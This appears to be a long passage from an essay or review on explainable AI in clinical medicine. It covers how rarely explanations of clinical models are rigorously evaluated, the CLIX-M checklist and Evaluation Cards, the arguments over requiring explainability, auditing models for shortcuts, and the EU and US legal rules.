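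Explanations are probably most useful when a clinician can check them against the patient. If an explanation of a chest X-ray mentions fluid at the base of the left lung, a radiologist can look for it. If SHAP attributes 30 percentage points of risk to lactate, a doctor can check the lactate value but not the 30 points. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) distinguishes support that helps clinicians verify a prediction from support that explains it. Cabitza (2024) describes a system for finding spinal fractures on X-rays that shows similar past cases both with and without a fracture, so the doctor has to compare the new image with both sets. A system that shows only cases matching its prediction gives the doctor evidence only for that prediction.

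Readers who can check the stated evidence also need to know what it implies. In one of the skin experiments, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma. The written explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Anyone could see that the halves differed, but to catch the error, a reader also had to know that a benign mole can be asymmetrical.

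## Why rigorous evaluation is rare

Most papers that explain a clinical model include no experiments like those in the previous section. Rigorous evaluation is also rare outside medicine. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched twelve leading computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced a new way to explain a model. About a third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable and may have been picked for that reason. About a fifth tested the method on people.

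### What reviewers have counted

The simplest way medical reviewers measure the shortage is to count the papers that explain their model at all. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) searched one database, Scopus, and found an explicit explanation method in only 16 of 169 studies. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, the share was 18.8%. Neither figure measures how often researchers test their explanations.

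*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* examined how 20 studies used explanations. Fifteen did not mention them, three used them only during development, and two showed them to users. None tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them.

Four other reviews cover only papers that explain a model, and record how the researchers checked the explanations. They are *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024); *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026); *Explainable Artificial Intelligence For The Detection and Characterisation of Stage B Heart Failure* (Salih, Brady and colleagues, 2026), which covers early heart failure; and *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*. Some of the reviewed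 papers used more than one kind of check.

| Review | Papers | No check on the explanations | Checks in the other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salih and colleagues, cardiology | 213 | 92 (43%) | 79 compared them with earlier research, 27 used automatic tests, 23 asked experts |
| Salih and colleagues, early heart failure | 20 | 10 (50%) | 7 compared them with earlier research, 3 used automatic tests |
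| Fotopoulos and colleagues, cancer imaging | 371 | 178 (48%) | 104 asked experts or users, 74 combined methods, 10 used quantitative measures |
| *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* | 61 | Not stated | 28 included a review by clinicians or experts, 8 used quantitative measures |

This table includes even slight checks. In cancer imaging, the quantitative measures mostly described the accuracy of the model's predictions, which does not measure the quality of its explanations. In cardiology, 11 of the 23 papers that consulted experts did not report how many, four relied on a single expert, and the largest reported panel had 13 experts.

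*A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Mohamed and colleagues of 69 cancer studies, 87% of which lacked a rigorous assessment of the explanations. This is compatible with the much lower figure of 48% in the table, which covers only studies with no check at all.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* grades the quality of evaluations by healthcare professionals. The reviewers screened 5,687 records and kept 51 studies. They rated only eight as having a low risk of bias, partly because of a sample-size rule that they call somewhat arbitrary. They rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk, however good its design, and any with 10 to 19 as moderate risk at best. The median study had 10 clinicians. The counts for the three grades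 add up to 52 studies instead of 51, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

Results looked best when researchers asked clinicians for their opinions. Clinicians found explanations useful in 20 of the 22 studies that measured usefulness directly, and understandable in 25 of the 33 that measured understandability directly. Among the eight studies with a low risk of bias, the three with the clearest evidence on diagnoses found no benefit from explanations. One was the experiment with neurosurgeons described in the previous section. In another, 28 clinicians assessed possible breast cancers, and their accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. In the third, 45 emergency doctors saw an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps during their routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

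The reviewers also report that explanations improved decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but this count is probably too high. It includes the study of neurosurgeons, although nearly all of their improvement came from the AI's answer rather than the saliency map. The study the reviewers call the most rigorous had 118 non-expert participants, although the review was supposed to cover clinicians.

### The review of 62 decision-support studies

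*Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) reviewed 62 studies. Its abstract refers to an absence of research on the fidelity of explanations, clinicians' trust or usability in real-world settings, which Barki and colleagues misleadingly repeat as a finding that no such research existed. But the body of the paper counts 16 studies that measured fidelity and nine with scores for clinicians' trust or agreement, though a later passage gives the share with formal trust scores as 22.5%, which would be about 14 studies.

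Abbas and colleagues also report that trust scores were 12 to 18 percentage points higher in studies that combined an accurate model with highly faithful explanations than in studies that did not measure their explanations quantitatively. This does not show that faithful explanations raise trust, because at most about 14 studies had trust scores, they involved different clinicians and tasks, and the models' accuracy could account for the difference. Although the paper is titled a meta-analysis, Abbas and colleagues explain that they could not carry out a formal one because the studies were too varied and reported too little data.

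A minority of the 62 studies measured fidelity or trust, and 18 involved clinicians in development or evaluation. These figures may overstate how common rigorous evaluation is in the field, because Abbas and colleagues excluded studies that scored below 5 on a ten-point quality checklist.

### No agreed target and no answer key

Researchers do not agree on what a good explanation is, which makes it harder to decide what to test. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, compared eleven surveys of explanation metrics, one of which had identified nearly a hundred. Some metrics shared a name but were calculated differently, and others measured the same property under different names. Nauta and colleagues list 12 properties that a thorough evaluation should cover, such as correctness and compactness. Results are hard to compare when teams measure different properties.

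But a single study needs only a specific goal. A hospital can test whether heat maps help its radiologists catch a model's errors without settling what interpretability means. Disagreement about definitions is therefore a good explanation for why results are hard to combine, but it does little to explain why 92 cardiology papers contained no check.

Patient records also contain no correct explanations. Developers can compare a predicted death with the recorded outcome, but no record shows how much a lactate value should have contributed to the prediction. Researchers can instead build cases in which they know the correct explanation. Salih and colleagues describe a study that created such data sets, and the simulated AI that sorted curves by their peaks and valleys is another example.

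Developers could also test an explanation method on a readable model. In the small pneumonia model, the asthma term is −0.5, so they could check whether LIME finds that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and by the right amount. They should not trust a method on a neural network if it fails on such a simple model, though passing would not guarantee that it works there.

Researchers may check explanations more often when they have something definite to compare them with. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that researchers checked the explanations in about 77% of mammography studies, compared with 43% of MRI studies. One possible reason is that breast radiologists have a standard vocabulary, BI-RADS, for describing what they see.

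However, researchers often test predictions badly too, even though predictions have standard measures and recorded outcomes. In the kidney review, only 12 of the 169 studies checked calibration, which is whether predicted risks match observed rates of the outcome. Suleiman and colleagues judged 164 of the studies to have a high risk of bias in their evaluation. Part of the shortage of rigorous evaluation therefore probably comes from weak standards across clinical prediction research, not from any special difficulty with explanations.

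### Automatic scores and their settings

Automatic tests are easy to run, but few researchers have checked whether better scores help anyone. In the experiments described earlier, explanations with good scores were not reliably clearer or more useful. A developer who improves a score therefore cannot tell whether doctors will benefit, and so has less reason to measure the score.

Nauta and colleagues also collect arguments for leaving people out of evaluations. Some researchers warn that people favour simple explanations that match their expectations, and would rate poorly a method that accurately described a network's odd behaviour. Others point out that user studies are rarely replicable. The first argument is right about faithfulness, since whether a pneumonia model uses asthma does not depend on anyone's opinion. But it does not justify concluding from a deletion score that doctors will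 make better decisions.

Scores also depend on settings, such as the colour that replaces deleted pixels. Researchers can try several settings and report only the best score, and readers cannot directly compare papers that used different settings. This is a reason to distrust a single score, but it does not justify publishing an explanation without any. Researchers can report results under several reasonable settings, as Karagoz and colleagues recommend for image thresholds.

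### The cost of clinicians' time

Experts are expensive, and Salih and colleagues point out that each medical field needs its own. Haas and colleagues say this is why many studies use laypeople or oversimplified tasks. Of the 51 imaging studies, 33 involved ten or fewer clinicians.

Not every project needs a large trial, however. The review of those imaging studies suggests that opinion surveys may be enough in early design, while a model nearly ready for use needs controlled experiments on diagnostic accuracy, and regulatory approval may require trials in clinical practice.

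Cost also cannot explain why researchers skip the cheap tests. A developer can randomise a network's weights and check whether the heat maps change without paying any doctors. If money were the main obstacle, automatic tests would be far more common than expert reviews, but in cardiology 27 papers used automatic tests and 23 used expert reviews. None of the quantitative checks in the dental studies formally tested faithfulness. In cancer imaging, reviews by experts or users far outnumbered quantitative measures, perhaps because asking a colleague to look at some heat maps takes less effort than designing a test.

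### When a familiar result counts as proof

Publication habits are another reason rigorous evaluation is rare. Free software makes a SHAP chart easy to produce, and many papers treat the chart as sound if its top features are known risk factors. For example, one cardiology paper described a model that predicts heart failure in people with diabetes. The explanation gave high importance to diuretics, high blood pressure and duration of diabetes, all of which earlier studies had reported in patients with heart failure.

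This kind of check is easy to pass. Salih and colleagues note that conditions such as heart failure have many contributing factors, so two explanation methods can produce different lists of factors that both match earlier research. Researchers can also cite the studies that agree with their explanation and ignore the rest. Among the 213 cardiology papers, Salih and colleagues found only one whose explanations contradicted earlier findings.

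Salih and colleagues describe even that contradiction as a novel finding rather than a failure. The paper concerned an inherited heart rhythm disorder, and Grad-CAM had highlighted the QRS complex, the part of a heart tracing that records the electrical signal spreading through the main pumping chambers. The finding may be novel, but no result can count against an explanation if a match is treated as confirmation and a mismatch as a discovery.

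Some reviewers accept plausibility as evidence too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review of 28 studies, presents clinically plausible explanations as an answer to whether clinicians can trust and understand a model's outputs, but a plausible explanation can still be unfaithful to the model.

Many of these papers are not mainly about explanation. A team that builds a heart-failure model may add a SHAP chart as a quick check for obvious faults, such as reliance on patients' ID numbers, and a list of familiar risk factors is mildly reassuring on that point. That check is not enough if the paper claims that the chart makes the model trustworthy. Habit is probably the most important cause of the shortage of rigorous evaluation, because it explains why papers omit even tests that are well defined and require few resources.

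### Guidelines, a common vocabulary and Evaluation Cards

Several groups have proposed standards that could change these habits. Jin and colleagues wrote clinical guidelines for explanations of medical images. As Salih and colleagues list them, the criteria are clinical relevance, understandability, truthfulness, informative plausibility and computational efficiency. The guidelines combine automatic tests with expert judgement, so a heat map has to both reflect the network and make sense to a radiologist. Under another set, INTRPRT, developers should involve enough of the intended users while they build and assess a model.

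Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, object that the guidelines of Jin and colleagues apply only to images and lack measures of how well explanations work in real clinical use. They also say that the guidelines consider only clinical attributes, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' criteria of truthfulness and computational efficiency.

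*Unifying VXAI* (2025), by Dembinsky and colleagues, addresses the confusion over metric names. According to Gipiškis and Kurasova, it draws on 362 publications, sorts their metrics into 41 groups by function, and classifies them along three dimensions. This could help a developer notice that two scores with different names measure the same thing. But a classification cannot show which settings a team used or whether the team's metric has been validated.

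Gipiškis and Kurasova designed the Evaluation Card to record such details. It is a form for researchers who propose a new metric, and it has four parts:

- Identity: the metric's name, the property it should measure, and whether the test relies on a program, ordinary people or experts.
- Scope and context: the types of model and data, and any assumptions, such as that the features are independent.
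- Implementation and validation: whether code is available, the evidence that the metric works, known failures, and ways to get a good score without a better explanation.
- Relationships and limitations: similar metrics, what to do when they disagree, and when not to use this one.

They fill in an example card for the deletion score, warning that an explanation can score well by selecting pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, and that the score can be misleading when features are correlated.

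The example also shows that the card has no field for the metric's formula or for whether higher or lower scores are better. The completed card treats a high deletion score as good, whereas researchers usually calculate it so that lower is better. Because the card is for papers that propose a metric, it would not affect the many clinical papers that use none.

### Applying CLIX-M to the sepsis model

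CLIX-M suits those clinical papers better. Brankovic and colleagues based its 14 items on a qualitative study of ethical risks in clinical AI and on recent research. Clinicians rate an explanation's relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales. Brankovic and colleagues recommend using several experts and advise against adding up the three ratings, because each measures something different.

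The table applies the checklist to the two-feature sepsis model, where SHAP attributes 30 percentage points to high lactate and 20 to confusion. The ratings for items 2 to 4 are guesses at what doctors might choose.

| CLIX-M item | Application to the sepsis explanation |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | To help a doctor decide what to check in a patient whom the model has flagged |
| 2. Domain relevance | Very relevant, because both features can be signs of severe infection |
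| 3. Coherence | Very coherent, because both raise the risk, as a doctor would expect |
| 4. Actionability | Actionable, because the doctor can repeat the lactate test and look for an infection |
| 5. Correctness | Ask experts for the most important sign in 100 past patients, and count how often SHAP ranks it first |
| 6. Confidence | Recalculate the average contributions on many random samples of patients, and report how much they vary |
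| 7. Consistency | Compare the marginal version of SHAP (30 and 20) with the conditional version (37.5 and 12.5) |
| 8. Robustness | If the software combines these versions, report how; a simple average would be 33.75 and 16.25 |
| 9. Causal validity | State that SHAP does not show whether lowering lactate would help the patient |
| 10. Narrative reasoning | Follow patients whose risk came mainly from lactate, and record how many developed sepsis |
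| 11. Bias and fairness | Compare errors across groups, such as patients with and without dementia, who may differ in how often staff record confusion |
| 12. Troubleshooting | Compare the main contributors in correct predictions and in false alarms |
| 13. Interpretation | Relate the findings to earlier research on sepsis models |
| 14. Limitations | State that SHAP hides the 20 points that appear only when both features are present |

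Item 12 could be especially useful. After an epileptic seizure, a patient can be confused and have high lactate without an infection. The model would predict a 60% risk of sepsis, and SHAP would describe that prediction accurately, so the explanation would not alert the doctor to the mistake. But if the developers examined the false alarms together, they might notice how many of the patients had just had a seizure and add recent seizures to the model as a feature.

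Items 7 and 8 are less helpful. Brankovic and colleagues suggest measuring consistency by comparing the order of the features and whether each one raises or lowers the risk. The two versions of SHAP give identical results on both, but they differ widely on how much more lactate matters than confusion. Averaging their results would hide this difference and produce numbers that follow neither rule for filling in absent features.

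None of the 14 items in CLIX-M explicitly covers whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Item 5 is called correctness, but Brankovic and colleagues mainly suggest comparing the explanation with clinical facts, such as the location of the disease on a scan. An unfaithful heat map could therefore score well on items 2 to 5 if it highlighted the diseased area. Doctors also rate whether an explanation is actionable, but the checklist does not require evidence that the explanation improves their decisions. A hospital that uses CLIX-M should add a test of faithfulness, such as deletion, and an experiment that compares doctors' decisions with and without the explanation.

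### Whether checklists improve evaluations

Neither CLIX-M nor the Evaluation Card comes with evidence that it improves evaluations. Brankovic and colleagues call CLIX-M provisional and propose to develop the checklist through a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions to move towards agreement. That could make the checklist more acceptable without showing that it works. Gipiškis and Kurasova argue that their card would make studies easier to compare, but do not test this.

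A journal could test a checklist by asking a random half of its authors to complete it while planning their studies. Graders who did not know which authors had used the checklist could then judge the evaluations. They would need to check which tests the authors ran, because authors can complete every item on the checklist by stating that they did not do it.

A reporting checklist can make researchers report a weak evaluation without making them carry out a better one. Brankovic and colleagues list TRIPOD, an older checklist for clinical prediction models, among those in widespread use. Yet Suleiman and colleagues rated none of the 169 kidney studies they reviewed, all published since 2021, as having a low overall risk of bias. The studies might have been worse without TRIPOD, and the review does not compare studies that followed it with studies that did not.

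## Whether clinical models should have to be explainable

Since few researchers test their explanations well, a rule that every clinical model must be explainable would bring many untested explanations into hospitals. Supporters of the rule argue that clinicians and patients still need reasons. Whether the rule is a good one depends largely on what it would require. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues oppose a general requirement for post-hoc explanations but think some decisions call for a readable model.

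### Clinicians who answer for their decisions

The main argument for a requirement has three premises:

1. Clinicians answer for the decisions they make with a model's help.
2. To answer for a decision, a clinician needs reasons that he or she can judge.
3. An explanation of the model supplies those reasons, and a bare prediction does not.

If all three are true, clinicians should not use a model that comes without an explanation.

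The first premise is widely accepted for models that advise a doctor. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, describe the worry that intensive-care doctors may hesitate to take responsibility for advice they do not understand. They cite a survey in which 71% of intensive-care professionals either disagreed that AI could be used reliably in their decisions or were unsure.

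The second premise is plausible, but the reasons need not be about how the model works internally. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) point out that doctors are accountable for their use of MRI scanners even though they don't fully understand how the machines work. In a later reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they say that doctors should at least understand the input data and its quality and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable.

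An explanation of a model cannot give a doctor every reason needed to decide on treatment. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to prevent an infection. Another waits for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both put safety first, and even a perfect explanation of the risk score would not settle which of them is right.

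The third premise is the weakest. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) distinguish, as Krishnan does, between explaining how a judgement came about and justifying it. If a model highlights the parts of a breast scan that led it to label a patient high risk, a doctor who disagrees with the label gains little reason to change her mind. A record of how often the model is right about similar patients might give her a better reason.

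Explanations might still help investigators after a mistake. Babic and colleagues accept this for readable models, but argue that a post-hoc explanation can mislead an investigation because it only approximates the black box. The argument from responsibility therefore supports giving clinicians evidence they can assess, but gives only limited support to requiring a heat map or SHAP chart for every black box.

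### A patient's claim to contest a decision

Patients have a separate claim because they bear the consequences. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, identify three concerns that might lead a patient to question an AI-assisted diagnosis: the patient may want to know how certain it is, may have expected a different diagnosis, or may suspect that something went wrong. A patient with the last concern needs a way to contest the result, which may include a right to a second opinion.

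Ploug and Holm argue that current explanation methods rarely answer patients' questions about a diagnosis. A surprised patient wants to know why the doctor diagnosed one disease and not another, but most methods list the features behind the chosen diagnosis. Patients may also ask who developed the system, whether anyone tested it for racial bias, and why the doctor followed its advice. Part of Ploug and Holm's argument relies on a mistaken description of LIME as explaining a system in general, when it explains individual predictions. But even a good LIME explanation would not answer most of these patients' questions.

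Contesting a model's output does not always require an explanation of how the model weighed its inputs. If the model used the result of a test that the patient never had, the hospital could provide a list of the recorded inputs, which would reveal the error.

Hidden value judgements are harder to contest. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a black box that recommends a course of chemotherapy. Neither doctor nor patient can tell whether the recommendation reflects a particular view of how much pain is worth a longer life, and Véliz and colleagues think this may undermine informed consent. Durán and Jongsma, in the article Véliz and colleagues were criticising, had already blamed such problems on a lack of choice, not on opacity. They would have the software rank several treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that the patient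 can choose. This helps, but the ranking still depends on what the developers told the model to maximise. A patient who cares more about comfort than survival needs to know if the list is ordered by survival, which developers can disclose even for a black box.

### When a less accurate model might serve patients better

Hatherley and colleagues defend readable models but don't claim that every model must be readable. They argue that a model's accuracy benefits patients only if clinicians use its output to make better decisions. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would produce better results. Studies find this is more common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. A more accurate black box could therefore do less good than a readable model that doctors are willing to use.

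A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose doctors alone are right in 70% of cases, a black box in 90% and a readable model in 85%. If doctors follow the black box in half of their cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, they are right in 80% of cases overall (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70%). If they follow the readable model in four-fifths of their cases, chosen the same way, they are right in 82% (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 70%).

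The result depends on how much more often doctors follow the readable model. If they followed it in only 60% of cases, they would be right in 79% of cases, and the black box would be better. Hatherley and colleagues support their case with research on how people respond to algorithms, but they do not cite a trial in which patients did better with the less accurate model.

Readability also doesn't guarantee that people will notice errors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a 2020 talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, describes an experiment in which people saw either a model's formula or only its output. Those who saw the formula were less likely to catch the model's obvious mistakes. This counts against assuming that readable models are safer in use, though the account does not suggest that the participants were clinicians.

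Hatherley and colleagues' conclusion is modest enough to withstand these objections. They reject a blanket preference for accuracy but accept that black boxes could bring large benefits. If Rudin is right that interpretable models can often match black boxes on tables of patient data, hospitals will have to choose between accuracy and interpretability less often with such data than with scans.

### The comparison with drugs

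The philosopher Alex John London opposes a general requirement. As Hatherley and colleagues present it, his argument is roughly this:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work even when nobody knows how. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain.
2. A black-box model of proven accuracy is in the same position.
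3. Choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk.
4. Without evidence of some compensating benefit, a blanket preference for simpler models is therefore "a lethal prejudice".

Medical history supports London's suspicion of plausible explanations. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

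Critics dispute the second premise. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a fixed algorithm can become unreliable when circumstances change. In their example, a model learns that patients near a toxic factory tend to have serious cancers. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model now overestimates the danger for people with that postcode, and some have unnecessary surgery. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that medicine treats some tools differently from pills. Only trained specialists may operate X-ray machines, because someone has to recognise when they go wrong.

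The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than most models meet. Regulators approve new drugs after clinical trials, but according to Babic and colleagues, most AI devices on the American market in 2021 had entered it through a route that requires similarity to an existing device and usually doesn't require a trial. London's argument is persuasive for a model that has passed a good trial, but it gives little support for using one that has only performed well on old records.

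### Validation in place of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, advise against requiring clinical models to be explainable. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to achieve their intended goals, such as trust, transparency and less bias, in decisions about individual patients. They also argue that rigorous testing, on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, pursues these goals more directly.

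Cinà and colleagues reply that a hospital can demand both thorough testing and an explanation. They also think the first premise applies mainly to images. A highlighted patch on a scan could mean many things, but a doctor who sees that a prediction depends on glucose and body mass index knows what those are. This is true, but the doctor can understand both features and still not know whether the model gave them the right weight.

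The pneumonia model is a better argument against relying on validation alone. Testing it on records from a second hospital with the same admission habits would also have missed the asthma error, and a trial could have revealed the error only by harming patients. The asthma graph revealed it at no risk to anyone. Validation on existing records can therefore replace explanation only when the records contain the answer to the doctor's question.

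Cinà and colleagues argue that because trials are slow and expensive and many fail, developers can save effort by using explanations to discard implausible models before running a trial. This supports explaining models during development, but it does not show that doctors need the explanations when treating patients.

### False understanding

Babic and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation can be worse than none:

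1. The explanation comes from a second algorithm fitted to the black box's outputs, so it may not give the actual reasons for a prediction.
2. People who read it come away believing that they understand the black box. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding".
3. People who wrongly think they understand a model are more likely to misuse it than people who know they do not.

The first premise describes LIME well, but not every method. Gradients come from the network's own calculations, and an explanation can be incomplete without being false. The second premise has support from the experiments in which explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

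Cinà and colleagues answer that researchers also misuse p-values, the usual measure of statistical significance, yet nobody concludes that significance testing should stop. They recommend training users and designing better displays. That is reasonable advice for developers, but a legislator who makes explanations compulsory before anyone has shown that such training works would risk harming patients.

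Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness. For a network that detects irregular heart rhythms, they would accept a black box if it is more accurate. But if a hospital has too few dialysis machines and a model helps to decide who gets one, they would use a readable model, even if it were less accurate, so that patients who are not given one can see the rule that the hospital applied to everyone. A post-hoc explanation would be inadequate because it might misstate the rule.

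### Trust based on reliability

Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor is justified in believing a black box's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, a theory they call computational reliabilism. This reliability can be assessed without explaining how the model works inside. For a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses, evidence could come from comparing its doses with known solutions and experimental data, checking that its results do not depend on arbitrary modelling choices, examining its record in use, and asking experts to assess it.

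One objection to explanations is that if a second algorithm explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second. A third algorithm could explain the second, but the doctor would then need a reason to believe the third.

This regress does not affect readable models, which need no second algorithm to explain them. It is also a weaker objection to post-hoc methods than Durán and Jongsma suggest. If testing can justify trust in a black box, it can also justify trust in an explanation method that nobody understands. The real difficulty is that researchers seldom test such methods on models whose workings they know, although they could.

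Véliz and colleagues point out that Durán and Jongsma call transparency unnecessary in one place and necessary in another. They add that a model may be reliable in one hospital or year but not in another, so someone has to keep checking it. Durán and Jongsma accept that other evidence, such as a measure of the model's uncertainty, could be added to their list. They also limit their claim in a way that matters for responsibility, saying that a reliable diagnosis justifies a belief about the patient's illness but does not by itself justify a treatment.

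Together, these four arguments make a strong case against requiring an explanation for every model, though none of them shows that explanations are useless. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

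### Auditing models for shortcuts

Several critics of bedside explanations would keep them for developers and auditors. In the talk that the Schwartz Reisman Institute describes, Ghassemi warned that explanations could make doctors trust bad advice, but recommended using them to find a model's flaws and biases. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want experts to verify AI outputs instead of relying on post-hoc explanations, but accept these explanations for debugging. An auditor, unlike a doctor with a sick patient, has weeks to follow up a suspicious result and can run the model again with altered inputs.

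The Covid-19 networks that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined in 2021 are a good test of this position. The networks looked accurate on images from familiar sources but did worse on images from new hospitals. That drop revealed a problem but not its cause. According to Abgrall and colleagues, DeGrave's team then used saliency maps and a generative network that alters an X-ray to bring out the features that separate one class from the other. The explanations pointed to text markers, such as the letter "R" beside the patient's right side, and to the patient's position.

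Shortcuts can be easier to recognise in tabular data, because the features have names. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of variables, without prior selection. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted death. The prediction may be accurate where the model was trained, but would become unreliable if the hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits.

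In both cases the auditors could recognise the shortcut once they saw it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the person checking the model does not know what to look for. They trained image models to rely on artefacts planted in the data, then tested whether feature attributions, concept methods and methods that identify influential training images would reveal the artefacts. None was effective, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

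An explanation is therefore better at producing suspects than at clearing a model. A sensible audit would combine it with other tests:

1. Try the model on patients from other hospitals. A sharp fall in accuracy suggests a shortcut.
2. Use explanations, and the knowledge of people who work with the data, to list possible shortcuts.
3. Change each suspect directly. If covering the letter "R" changes the predicted diagnosis, the model relies on it.

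The second step matters most when every hospital shares the shortcut. For example, a network that recognises collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them could pass the first test at any hospital. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious still cannot declare the model free of shortcuts, because the third step checks only for those on the list.

### What European and American law requires

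Neither of the two relevant articles in the EU's AI Act requires developers to explain a model's reasoning, though people often claim that the Act does.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment under European device law. Their operation must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system, such as a hospital, so Article 13 gives patients no right to an explanation. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and performance for particular groups. The instructions must also describe any technical means of explaining the output, but only "where applicable".

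Ploug and Holm cite Article 13 as part of a growing legal demand for explainability. Abgrall and colleagues more accurately read it as requiring documentation and information, without prescribing explanation tools or a particular level of explainability. A developer probably could not satisfy it by providing only a score that no doctor knows how to interpret, but clear instructions and good performance data might be enough for a black-box model.

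Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to have a deployer explain an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for emergency patient triage, some public decisions about eligibility for healthcare, and the pricing of health insurance. It would not normally cover software that reads scans, which is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on the list. A patient whom triage software placed low in the queue could ask what part the software played, but the article does not mention feature weights or the model's internal workings.

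Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 and the high-risk rules for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and the high-risk rules for medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The original dates may therefore have changed, so developers and hospitals should check the current consolidated text.

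The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Abgrall and colleagues report that experts disagree over whether this amounts to a right to explanation. The regulation's main provision on automated decisions concerns those based solely on automated processing, which limits its relevance when a doctor makes the final decision.

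In the United States, whether decision-support software explains its recommendations helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Under a 2016 statute, such software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data it is based on and the results of its validation. It also recommends showing which patient information the software used and which was missing.

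Software that fails this criterion is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. Babic and colleagues note that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the agency had cleared or approved by 2021 were black boxes. Another of the four criteria denies the exemption to software that analyses medical images, so a company that sells a network for reading X-rays cannot avoid regulation by adding a heat map.
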